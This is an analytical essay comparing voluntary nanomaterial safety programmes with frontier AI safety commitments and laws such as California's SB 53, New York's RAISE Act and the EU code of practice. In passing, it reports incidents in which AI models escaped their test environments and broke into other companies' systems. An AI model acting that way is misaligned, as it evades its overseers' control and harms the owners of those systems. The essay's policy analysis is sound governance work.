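The public has little evidence so far on how well SB 53 works. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe several choices California still faces, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They regard the law as a critical first step, but one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group behind it, so this is a sympathetic assessment.

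### A promise beside its clause

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to release a model at its "High" threshold only after safeguards had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The matching clause in California's statute instead requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

The clause is weaker than OpenAI's promise, which sets out what the safeguards have to achieve. A company could satisfy the clause by explaining that a committee reviews the safeguards before each release, even if the committee can approve a release with poor safeguards.

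But SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own framework. If OpenAI's promise is part of the framework it publishes under the law, releasing a "High" model with no safeguards would be illegal. The attorney general would have a much harder case if OpenAI had added some safeguards and judged them sufficient, because the framework leaves that judgement to the company.

SB 53 has no direct equivalent to the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments, which is to halt if a company cannot keep a risk below its threshold. California requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to them. The state can therefore enforce a promise to halt only if a company chooses to include it in its framework.

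### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that SB 53 mirrored the RAISE Act, a bill the New York legislature had already passed. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless say that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both accounts can be right about New York, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In both states, the nearest model was another statute, so the voluntary commitments had at most an indirect influence.

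The EU instead passed the binding law first. The AI Act of 2024 sets broadly worded duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for each developer to write a framework with defined levels of risk, much like the ones companies had been publishing since 2023. Company practice thus appears to have influenced the code, which now helps define what the law means in practice.

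| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing test | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California's | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
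| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Most of the leading American developers signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta and xAI later joined the 2026 accord, which has no penalties.

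A company that refused to join the NMSP could send EPA nothing, whereas Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and, without the code, has to show in some other way that it does. The code therefore rewards companies for signing in a way the NMSP did not, by giving them a clearer and probably cheaper way to meet a duty they cannot escape. The code's force depends on the European Commission's willingness to use its powers. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, which could outweigh the profit from an early release.

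### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

Like the FTC's power over deceptive promises, SB 53 gives a cautious company a reason to write a weaker framework. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain threshold, and another promises only to consider appropriate measures. If both models reach the threshold and both companies keep training, only the first has broken the law.

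SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot avoid this risk by making no promises. But the law sets almost no minimum for what they must promise in it, so a company can discuss all ten topics in noncommittal language.

Other pressures discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A company that does so has to publish a justification within 30 days, which gives journalists and rivals something to criticise. The penalties are small enough that a company may care more about its reputation than about the fine. A developer that signed the EU code has to meet more specific terms in Europe, so it may gain little from a vaguer policy in California.

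Companies also limit their exposure by separating legal duties from voluntary promises. OpenAI did this with its compliance document of May 2026, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation has a legitimate purpose, since a company may try an ambitious safety measure only if it can abandon it without breaking the law. But the most ambitious promises may then be the hardest to enforce.

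Putting a voluntary policy in a separate document may not fully protect a company. The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the company's framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. That ban would cover a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy when it did not, but it is less clear whether it would cover a promise the company made sincerely and later dropped.

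Companies' revisions to their frameworks since SB 53 took effect do not settle the question. Anthropic rewrote its framework within weeks, in February 2026, but gave competition as its reason. Google DeepMind's revision in April made its framework more demanding. As with the nanotechnology rules, the order of events alone is weak evidence. Comparing each company's older framework with its legal one, promise by promise, would provide better evidence by showing which commitments the company left out of the enforceable text.

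### California's proposals for mandatory standards

A company has less to gain from vague promises if the state sets minimum standards. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for California to set them for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and verified plans for shutting down models. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Incident reporting would also expand, which could close some of the gaps in SB 53's definitions.

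These proposals are not law. Newsom's office justified them partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. EPA had argued similarly when it cited the 90 per cent of materials that the NMSP had missed. Both used the shortcomings of an earlier approach to argue for a stronger one, although California's earlier approach was already partly binding.

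If California does write baseline standards, it could start from common practice on safeguards for deployed models, which every framework in METR's comparison included. The frameworks offer less help on when to halt development, because those conditions are less common and differ between companies. To cap self-improvement, the state could borrow from Anthropic's threshold for automated research, one of the few attempts to define a dangerous rate of progress. But Anthropic and METR disagreed over that threshold, so a regulator with the power to stop a company's research would want a clearer measure that could survive a challenge in court.

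## Whether voluntary programmes delay binding rules

EPA opened the NMSP in January 2008 and did not finish its reporting rule until January 2017. Critics of voluntary programmes regard such waits as their main cost, because a government with a programme under way can put off a binding rule by saying it needs to see the results first. Their argument makes four claims:

1. A binding rule was feasible when the voluntary programme began.
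2. The programme lowered the pressure for a rule or gave officials a reason to wait.
3. Harm or ignorance grew in the meantime.
4. The programme therefore cost more than it gave.

If no rule was feasible, the programme delayed nothing. If officials would have waited anyway, the programme was not the cause.

### The calls for mandatory reporting in 2005

EPA held its first public meeting on nanomaterials in June 2005 to discuss a voluntary pilot programme. In written comments, the environmental group NRDC and 16 others, including Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, called the plan "inadequate and inappropriate" (NRDC 2005). They wanted EPA to require toxicity tests and to treat every engineered nanomaterial as a new chemical, so that companies would have to notify the agency before making one. They also wanted EPA to presume that a nanomaterial might pose an unreasonable risk until its manufacturer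 showed otherwise.

Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) took a milder position. Denison (2007) explained in *Statement of Richard A. Denison* that it had supported a voluntary programme in 2005 as a short first step, on condition that EPA prepared mandatory reporting rules at the same time. Companies would have had 6 to 12 months to sign up and three more months to report. EPA's advisory committee called the reporting rules a "near-term need", and according to Denison, the agency told the committee in 2005 that it had already started work on them.

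Not all of the industry opposed regulation. Gaidos reported in *Time to Regulate Nanoparticle Safety?* that the industry itself volunteered for tighter regulation and oversight at the June meeting.

EPA published its own plan for the programme in July 2007, dropping both the deadlines and the reporting rules. Denison withdrew his group's support and asked for mandatory reporting instead. EPA restored a six-month target for submissions in the final design, but not the reporting rules.

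### Whether a rule was feasible

The easiest rule for EPA to write was one requiring companies to report what they already knew, and EPA had the legal power to do this from the start. While the agency was still drafting its rules, its inspector general found that it had the authority to regulate nanomaterials but lacked the exposure and toxicity data to do so effectively. That finding supported a reporting rule, whose purpose was to collect such data.

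Restricting a nanomaterial would have been much harder. NRDC and its allies noted that a 1991 court ruling, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, had weakened EPA's legal power to restrict dangerous chemicals. They thought Congress would eventually have to act. EPA's power to order new tests was also limited.

The lack of agreed test methods was a good reason to delay an order for new tests, but not the reporting rule, which required none. Industry groups used it against that rule anyway. Denison writes in *Why is the nanotech industry so intent on keeping EPA from doing its job?* that they wanted EPA first to specify exact test methods and to use evidence of risk to choose which materials companies had to report. EPA would have needed the missing reports to do that. One trade association also argued that the law did not let EPA require separate reports on different nanoscale forms of a chemical.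 According to *At last* (Denison and McCormick, 2017), EPA rejected such narrow readings of its powers in the final rule.

Definitions were a more serious obstacle. A voluntary programme can leave its boundaries vague, but a company that faces penalties needs to know whether the rule covers its powder. EPA's eventual test for when a new particle size needs its own report shows how complicated such definitions can be. But France had a mandatory register running by 2013, so the problem could be solved. An American reporting rule was probably feasible well before 2017, though perhaps not as early as 2005.

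### Whether the NMSP gave officials a reason to wait

The clearest request to delay regulation came from industry. EPA's *Meeting Summary Report* (2007) covers a public meeting on the draft NMSP that August. James Cooper, speaking for the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, asked EPA to give the programme a chance to work before regulating. He also argued that a parallel rule would discourage volunteers, because small companies might attend only to what the law required.

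Terry Davies, a former EPA official who advised the Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told the same meeting that a binding rule developed alongside the voluntary programme would avoid delay and encourage companies to take part. When the programme opened five months later, he warned in the project's *EPA Takes First Step In Filling Nanotech Information Gaps* that a "sequential approach" would leave nanomaterials unregulated for far too long. EPA in effect followed the sequence that Cooper had hoped would encourage participation, but few companies joined.

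EPA's own statements are more ambiguous. In the launch notice, EPA promised to keep considering its legal powers while the programme ran. It also wrote that data received in the first six months would be "a factor" in deciding whether to require information. EPA said on the programme's web page that it planned to consider its regulatory powers at the time of the two-year report, or earlier if it had learned enough. This comes close to a policy of waiting for results, but the direct evidence about officials' motives is thin, and no official in these documents says that EPA was holding back a rule because of the NMSP.

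However, the timing suggests that the voluntary programme and the work on binding rules may be linked. EPA told its advisers in 2005 that it had begun work on reporting rules, but NRDC's *White House Should Finalize Nano Reporting Rule* dates the start of that work to 2009, and the interim report on the NMSP came out in January of that year. In his blog post *Nano Confessions*, Denison describes the interim report as the first time EPA had been willing to state publicly that it would need mandatory rules, though he admits to "reading between the lines a bit".

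The programme also increased the pressure for a rule, because everyone could see when it failed. Three days after the launch, the law firm WilmerHale warned companies in *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) that low participation might lead to a more burdensome mandatory rule. EPA later used the low participation to justify a mandatory rule. The NMSP therefore probably delayed the start of work on the rule and then strengthened the case for it.

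### Where the time went

Nearly twelve years passed between EPA's first public meeting and the final rule. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, dates the start of the White House review to 22 November 2010, and the legal news site JD Supra reports that EPA submitted a replacement on 6 October 2014. The last dates come from Bergeson and Hutton (2016), in *EPA Submits Final TSCA Rule on Nanomaterials to OMB for Review*. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft regulations.)

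| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| EPA designs the voluntary programme | June 2005 to January 2008 | 31 |
| The programme runs | January 2008 to January 2010 | 24 |
| EPA finishes its draft rules | January to November 2010 | 10 |
| The drafts sit at the White House | November 2010 to October 2014 | 47 |
| The White House reviews a narrower draft | October 2014 to April 2015 | 6 |
| The public comments and EPA revises | April 2015 to October 2016 | 18 |
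| The White House reviews the final rule | October 2016 to January 2017 | 3 |

The longest stage began ten months after the NMSP closed and took up a third of the total time. Denison (2014), in *A hint of movement in the Super Slo-Mo that is nanoregulation*, reports rumours that the strongest resistance came from officials whose job was to promote nanotechnology, and who supposedly thought that even a duty to report would stigmatise the materials. This is hearsay, but the four-year stall is well documented, and the voluntary programme does not explain it.

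The stall also seems to have weakened the eventual rule. EPA had sent the White House two proposals in 2010. One was the reporting rule, and the other would have required companies to notify EPA at least 90 days before putting certain nanomaterials to a new use, giving the agency a chance to review a product before it reached the market. EPA dropped the notification proposal in 2014, and Denison suspected this was part of a deal to get the reporting rule moving.

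The NMSP accounts for about 38 months of the delay, on a rough calculation. The advisory committee sent its advice to EPA in November 2005, but the agency started drafting only after the interim report of January 2009. If it had started when it received the advice, and every later stage had taken just as long, the final rule would have appeared in late 2013.

This estimate of about three years is probably too high, since EPA used what it learned from the NMSP to write the rule. An earlier draft would also have reached the White House under a different president, who might have approved it quickly or blocked it. In late 2016, the law firm Keller and Heckman warned in *Several TSCA Rulemakings Pending OMB Review* that many pending rules might not be issued before the inauguration on 20 January 2017, which would let the new administration change them. EPA issued the nanomaterials rule days before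 the inauguration.

### What happened to the market in the meantime

Denison and McCormick cite an OECD report that the number of products containing nanomaterials rose fivefold between 2006 and 2011. Davies told the 2007 meeting that companies were introducing about five such products a week. At that rate, about 520 would have reached the market during the NMSP's two years. Sean Murdock of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, replied that news coverage exaggerated the market and that only a few of the group's members were producing nanomaterials on a commercial scale.

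It is much easier to show that ignorance about nanomaterials persisted than that harm grew. A larger market does not prove greater harm, and EPA was regulating part of it. By NRDC's count, the agency had reviewed more than 160 applications for new nanomaterials since 2005, and makers of carbon nanotubes were already working under binding orders. The gap in regulation mainly concerned nanoscale forms of existing chemicals. There is no good evidence that the missing reports led to injuries, though without them EPA was poorly equipped to detect any.

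EPA could have had most of the programme's benefits in much less time. Only 16 companies and associations had reported by the six-month deadline, which already showed that volunteers would not give EPA a full picture of the market. By then EPA could also have been well into drafting a rule. The NMSP's record is a good reason to keep working on a rule while companies decide whether to volunteer data, but it gives little reason to stop asking them for it.

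### How long the first AI law took

California acted much faster than EPA after the first voluntary commitments on frontier AI.

| | Nanomaterials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary programme begins | January 2008 | July 2023 |
| Government adopts a binding rule | January 2017 (108 months) | September 2025 (26 months) |
| The rule takes effect | August 2017 (115 months) | January 2026 (30 months) |

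On these figures EPA took about four times as long as California, but this does not show that the AI commitments caused less delay, because EPA was writing a federal rule under an old statute while California's legislature was passing a new state law. The federal comparison looks quite different. By December 2026, 41 months after the White House commitments, Congress had passed no comparable law. At the same point after the NMSP's launch, EPA's drafts had been at the White House for about seven months.

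The result also depends on the starting date. Marchant's 2019 paper on AI describes the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that researchers agreed on at a conference in 2017. California took more than eight years from that conference to adopt binding rules, almost as long as EPA took from the launch of the NMSP.

The intervals also cannot show what would have happened without voluntary commitments. California could have had a law a year earlier, with the same White House commitments in place, if Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024. A large part of the 26 months therefore reflects his decision not to sign it.

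### The 2026 accord and the override of state laws

The accord of September 2026 can do little to delay federal legislation on AI safety, because Trump opposes such legislation anyway. It could still affect Congress, where an undecided member might conclude that the companies are already handling the problem. But on the day of the signing, House Speaker Johnson blamed the lack of legislation on the speed of the technology and the lack of consensus. As with the NMSP, there is little direct evidence that officials used the voluntary measure as a reason to wait.

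Supporters of the accord disagree about where it should lead. The signatories presented it as a start that might turn into law over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards "a self-regulation standard". Five more years without a law would be a failure if the accord is a stopgap, but someone who wants self-regulation could count them as a success. None of the deadlines the companies accepted in December 2026 concerns legislation, so they do not settle whether the accord should lead to law.

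The federal government can also try to block existing binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect the following month.

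A voluntary accord could therefore help displace existing laws, which would be worse than delaying new ones. Officials who want to override the states could cite it as a national standard that makes state laws unnecessary. If they succeeded, an unenforceable promise would replace a duty that California can enforce. So far, the accord does not seem to have reduced the pressure for regulation in California, where Newsom proposed much stronger rules less than three months after the signing.

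### Whether soft law is the only measure available at first

In his 2019 paper, Marchant defended soft law on the grounds that the alternative is usually nothing, calling it "often the only game in town, at least initially". He expected no comprehensive AI regulation for some time unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly designed response. He thought governments should certainly pursue binding rules where they were practical.

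He later used nanotechnology as his example in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), recalling discussions 15 years earlier in which some people had insisted that only hard law could govern it. He wrote that the United States still had "no nano-specific hard law" in place. That is wrong if hard law includes reporting duties, because EPA's reporting rule had been in force since August 2017. He may have meant rules that restrict the materials themselves, but EPA had been imposing binding conditions on individual nanotube makers since before 2010.

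Critics such as Denison and Davies reply that whether hard law is available depends on political choices. EPA had the power to require reports throughout the period that Marchant describes. It chose to try a voluntary programme first, and the White House then left the drafts pending for almost four years. If officials were choosing not to use hard law, its slow arrival is poor evidence that it was unavailable.

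The length of formal procedure is a better argument for Marchant's side. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* notes that an agency often needs more than a year to turn a proposed rule into a final one. EPA took 21 months, which is a long time in AI but less than a sixth of the time between its first meeting and its final rule. Legislatures can also move quickly once they have agreed on what they want. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after Wiener expanded the bill, although the work on SB 1047 and the expert report had come first.

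Marchant is right that a company or a government can adopt a voluntary measure sooner, and some protection in the first year is better than none. This is a reason to start with soft law, but it doesn't justify waiting for soft law to finish before drafting anything else. His argument is therefore compatible with Davies's call to work on both in parallel. The Brookings article also recommends using proven soft law to shape later legislation, and says that regulation suits applications where failures have a high human cost. Frontier AI meets that description, since developers' own lists of its dangers include biological weapons.

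### Designs that limit delay

Marchant's 2019 paper quotes a recommendation from Britain's House of Lords that an AI code could in time become the basis for statutory regulation, "if and when this is determined to be necessary". A government that intends to follow this recommendation can decide in advance when it will judge whether regulation is necessary and what criteria it will use. Advisers on nanotechnology proposed several ways to do this.

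The simplest safeguard against delay is an expiry date, but it works only if something binding takes effect when the programme ends. In 2005 a working group of EPA's advisory committee suggested, in a draft for public discussion, that the voluntary programme should be "time-limited", with a full evaluation after perhaps 24 months (NPPTAC, 2005). The draft left open whether EPA should develop rules during the programme or afterwards, which turned out to be the more important question. The NMSP ended on schedule, but the final rule came seven years later.

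The White House commitments of 2023 have the opposite design, since the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. This avoids a gap in protection, but it sets no deadline for writing the regulation.

Another option is to set a participation target and regulate if companies miss it. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) advised Defra to be ready to make its reporting scheme mandatory "without delay" if participation was poor, but did not define "poor". The scheme received only 13 submissions, yet Britain never made it mandatory. American companies likewise knew that low participation might bring a rule, but not how low it had to be or how soon the rule would follow.

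A numerical target would be harder to ignore, but the choice of number matters. Suppose EPA had promised to propose a rule unless the programme reached half its forecast by the six-month deadline. EPA had forecast 180 participants, so it would have needed 90. It had only 16, so it would have had to start on the rule in July 2008, 28 months before it actually sent drafts to the White House. If the target had instead been half of the 144 submissions forecast for the first year, EPA would have needed 72. It had reports on 91 materials, largely thanks to one supplier, so the programme would have met the target.

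The same problem would arise with frontier AI. Congress would learn little from six companies signing up if an important developer stayed out, so a target should measure coverage. It could also measure conduct, such as by requiring every signatory to publish an auditor's findings by a certain date. If companies missed that target, a mandatory audit would follow.

Somebody must also have the power to act when companies miss the target. The task force that oversees the accord has no statutory authority. An agency may also be unable to keep a promise to regulate, because the White House can hold up its draft rules, as EPA found. A legislature can solve this by passing the binding rule at the start and suspending it while companies meet the target. Officials would then not need to win a new political fight after the voluntary programme failed. But the legislature would have to write the rule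 when it knows least about the technology.

A government can also set a mandatory minimum and leave more ambitious work to volunteers. Denison proposed something close to this in 2007. Every company would have to report basic facts about its nanomaterials, while EPA's voluntary programme would concentrate on harder tasks such as measuring workers' exposure and testing protective equipment. Careless companies could not avoid reporting by declining to volunteer, and EPA could learn which materials were on sale without waiting for volunteers.

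SB 53 has a similar structure, because large developers must publish a safety framework but can promise more than the law requires. Companies may do only the minimum, as Cooper feared small chemical firms would. That worry is reasonable for costly extra tests, but it is a weak objection to requiring basic information, since most companies had not volunteered that either.

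## Where the comparison breaks down

Denison's proposal for a binding minimum with voluntary extras came from experience with chemicals. The proposal suits AI only if AI shares the features that produced the nanotechnology programmes' results.

### What an argument from analogy needs

An argument from analogy uses a source that people know fairly well to draw conclusions about a target they want to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have living creatures too.

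Reid's argument is weak because he had little reason to think that a moon or an axis produces life. The philosopher Mary Hesse called similarities between the source and the target, such as having a moon, horizontal relations. Vertical relations, for which Reid had little evidence, are the connections within each case, including what causes what. A good argument needs similarities in the features that caused the result.

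Other similarities matter much less. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an analogy as a system of relations shared by two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The difference between a carbon nanotube and a file of model weights therefore does not matter in itself.

Most companies stayed out of the NMSP. They knew far more than EPA about their materials, disclosure could bring restrictions, and there was no penalty for staying out. AI developers also know more than governments about their systems and face few penalties for withholding information, so the comparison holds in those respects. However, several differences change how likely a voluntary commitment is to work.

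| Nanomaterials | Frontier AI | Effect on voluntary commitments for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of scattered manufacturers | A few large developers | More likely to work |
| Little public attention | Close public attention | More likely to work |
| Properties that instruments can measure | Abilities that change with use and further training | Less likely to work |
| Mostly local and gradual harm | Possibly large and fast harm | More reason to comply, but failure costs far more |
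| Particles that do not multiply | Weights that anyone can copy once released | Less likely to work |
| Established chemicals laws and agencies | New laws or none | Less likely to work |
| Mild rivalry between states | Intense rivalry between states | Less likely to work |

### Few developers and close public attention

Because there are few frontier AI developers, a few signatures can cover most of the field, and promises are easier to monitor. EPA struggled even to find the companies that made nanomaterials, whereas the six companies that signed the 2026 accord are publicly known. Developers can also monitor each other, which helps if each keeps its promise only as long as the others do.

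This advantage may not last. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026) notes that people in other countries often reverse-engineer new technology, and that nations rarely keep a technological lead for long. If dozens of companies could train dangerous models, the AI industry would look much more like the nanotechnology industry.

Opposition to nanotechnology was sometimes fierce, but it stayed small. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who published a commentary comparing the field with AI in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023, recall in an article for The Conversation that researchers faced public protests and even a bombing campaign. But according to *Frames and comparators*, an article on the public debate over synthetic biology, critics of nanotechnology never mobilised much of the public, and the press wrote mostly about the benefits. Newspapers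 were unlikely to report that a nanotube maker had ignored a code. In autumn 2026, by contrast, reporters, a parliamentary committee and the FTC were all questioning AI developers about safety.

Public attention also makes secrecy riskier for companies, as the biotechnology industry found. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how American companies spent years opposing mandatory labels on genetically modified food because they feared labels would scare customers. Their opposition became the main target of the campaign against them. When Vermont required labels, consumers' trust in the food rose. An AI developer that withholds safety evidence may likewise draw more suspicion than the evidence would have. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, though it does little about breaches that outsiders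 can't detect.

### Abilities that are hard to measure

Scientists can link some of the dangers of nanotubes to their shape. When researchers put multi-walled carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of animals, those thicker than about 37 nanometres caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the body's cavities. Thinner ones were less potent (Wagner, Schulz and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential*). A company could therefore promise not to sell nanotubes above a certain diameter, and a customer with a good microscope could check.

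Nanomaterials are easier to measure than AI models, but they were not easy to measure in 2008, and some still aren't. In the laboratory tests behind *Human Health Risk Assessment During the Synthesis and Application of Engineered Nanomaterials*, two instruments measured airborne silver nanoparticles at 0.36 and 3.99 micrograms per cubic metre. The readings differed by a factor of 11, though both were above the exposure limit of 0.19. The reading for carbon nanotubes was 0.261, well below their limit of 1. *New approach methodologies for next-generation risk assessment of nanomaterials and nano-enabled products*, a 2026 review, still lists poor standardisation and differences between laboratories among the obstacles to better tests.

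A commitment that relies on a single test is less likely to work for an AI model than for a material, because a model's abilities depend partly on what people do with it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities, be applied in unpredictable ways, and pose risks during development. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and finds it safely below a threshold for biological weapons. In March, a customer retrains it on laboratory records and connects it to software for designing experiments. The January result may no longer apply, even though the developer kept its promise to test before release.

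An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access, while a nanotube maker has little control over its powder after selling it. Commitments to monitor use are therefore more promising in AI, as long as only the developer has the weights.

### Large, fast and irreversible harm

Nanomaterials mostly endanger people who breathe them in at work, and any disease may take years to appear. A worker who falls ill decades later may not know which employer's dust caused it. An AI disaster could happen within days, and investigators might trace it to one company's model. Fear of that outcome gives a developer a much stronger reason to keep its promises than most nanotube makers had.

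Fear of a disaster can motivate a company only up to a point, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion could spend $1 billion on safeguards that cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguards would save society $2 billion on average, so they are worth buying. But even if the disaster destroyed the company, they would save its owners only $400 million on average, which is less than they cost, so a developer that cared only about its owners would not buy them voluntarily.

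Fast harm also leaves less time to correct a failed programme. EPA's slow progress towards a reporting rule does not seem to have caused a catastrophe, but if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, a government might not get a second chance.

Mistakes are hard to undo once a developer has released a model's weights. Nobody can gather up nanoparticles that have washed into a river either, but the particles do not multiply, and the manufacturer can stop making more. One set of released weights can be copied for any number of users.

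Partial compliance with a code may protect people less in frontier AI than in nanotechnology. If one of twenty nanotube makers ignores a code on dust, workers at the other nineteen are as safe as before. But one AI developer's failure may undo everyone else's restraint if a single public model could spread the danger. Suppose six developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance each year of keeping a dangerous model's weights from becoming public. There is a 26 per cent chance that at least one fails in the first year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. A 95 per cent success rate, though excellent for a workplace code, would be inadequate for this kind of danger.

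### Weaker institutions and stronger rivals

EPA ran the NMSP with an existing chemicals law behind it, and some established agencies have made voluntary programmes work very well. Marchant and colleagues' best example is a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme that has, since the 1990s, invited developers of genetically modified foods to submit safety data before they sell a new product. Every company that has introduced such a food has gone through the process, although it is voluntary. Two legal scholars whom Marchant and colleagues cite call it voluntary in name but "virtually compelled in fact".

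The FDA's success shows that the NMSP's low participation was not inevitable, but also that an agency's involvement is not enough to secure participation. Marchant and colleagues suggest that food companies took part because they would have lost the trust of regulators and the public if they had skipped the process. Makers of nanoscale versions of existing chemicals could sell their products without EPA's trust.

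The task force overseeing the 2026 accord has less power than either agency, so the accord is less likely to work than a similar FDA programme would be. The gap is smaller in California and the European Union, where developers already have binding duties.

Rivalry between states weakens voluntary commitments further. A government that fears falling behind has less reason to threaten companies with regulation, and companies can cite foreign competitors to justify loosening their promises. Nanotechnology had a milder version of this problem. The US government has put more than $43 billion into nanotechnology research through its national initiative, so it was promoting the industry while considering how to regulate it.

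Because leads rarely last, a country gains less from rushing, but a developer also has less time to pause before its rivals catch up. Anthropic's promise to delay depends partly on having a lead. A model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous and that money spent on safety can backfire if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

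### Rules for machines that did not exist

The Foresight Institute's guidelines are hard to compare with frontier AI safety commitments because their main subject was hypothetical. In February 1999, a group that included the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler met in Monterey, California, to discuss rules for molecular manufacturing, the idea of building products with molecular precision. The best-known fear was that tiny self-copying machines, which nobody had built then or has built since, would consume everything on Earth and leave only "grey goo".

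By 2004 the Foresight Institute had turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule, for maximum totals of 40, 40 and 55. Some rules were very specific. For example, any self-copying machine had to depend on something it could not find in nature, such as an exotic source of energy. It also had to store its instructions in a code that any copying error would destroy, so that it could not evolve.

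A company's self-score on such rules meant very little. Four of the eight rules for industry were about avoiding self-copying machines or making them safe. A company that made stain-resistant coatings could have claimed full marks on all four, or 20 of the 40 points, just because it had no such machines.

Jacobstein (2006), the guidelines' lead author, did not regard them as sufficient. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, he called researchers' own judgement an imperfect first line of defence. He hoped that later versions would be specific enough to support an enforceable framework, perhaps with certified laboratories and random inspections. He also acknowledged that openly discussing long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines harder for people to accept.

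The White House commitments of 2023 also dealt with largely hypothetical dangers, such as a model breaking into computer systems or copying itself, which a sceptic could reasonably have compared with grey goo. But some of these dangers partly arrived in little more than three years. By summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

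A reader could not have predicted this difference from the two texts. The state of each technology was better evidence. AI models already existed and were improving quickly, while replicators, or self-copying machines, had no working prototype. The companies that made the AI commitments were also building the models. Safety frameworks later added tests to show when a model was approaching a dangerous ability, but the Foresight scorecards could not show how close a laboratory was to building a replicator.

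It therefore makes sense to write rules for dangers that may never arrive, as long as the rules include a way to detect them. But a company's willingness to sign such a rule is weak evidence that it will comply, because a promise to halt at a distant threshold requires almost no sacrifice until a valuable model reaches it. Applying rules to real cases also reveals bad wording. Anthropic has had to revise its research threshold repeatedly, while the Foresight Institute never had a machine to test its rules on.

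### What is known about harm from nanomaterials

If nanomaterials turned out to be safe, the weakness of the codes may not have mattered. Marchant and colleagues lean towards this view. They conclude that people exaggerated both the risks and the benefits, and that there is no evidence of a new wave of diseases like mesothelioma or silicosis among people who make nanomaterials.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion implies. Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues (2024), in *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials*, studied 136 workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Workers with higher estimated exposure over ten years tended to have worse lung function, including how much air they could force out in one second, even after the researchers accounted for smoking, age and other factors. But the researchers estimated up to ten years of exposure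 from only two to four days of workplace measurements, and they tested lung function only once. The study is a warning sign, but it cannot establish that nanomaterials caused the difference.

*Club Cells*, a review of occupational lung hazards, describes a study of 14 factories in Taiwan that compared 124 workers who handled nanomaterials with 77 who did not. After six months, handling nanomaterials was associated with changes in markers of lung damage. These changes are not a disease, though they may come before one.

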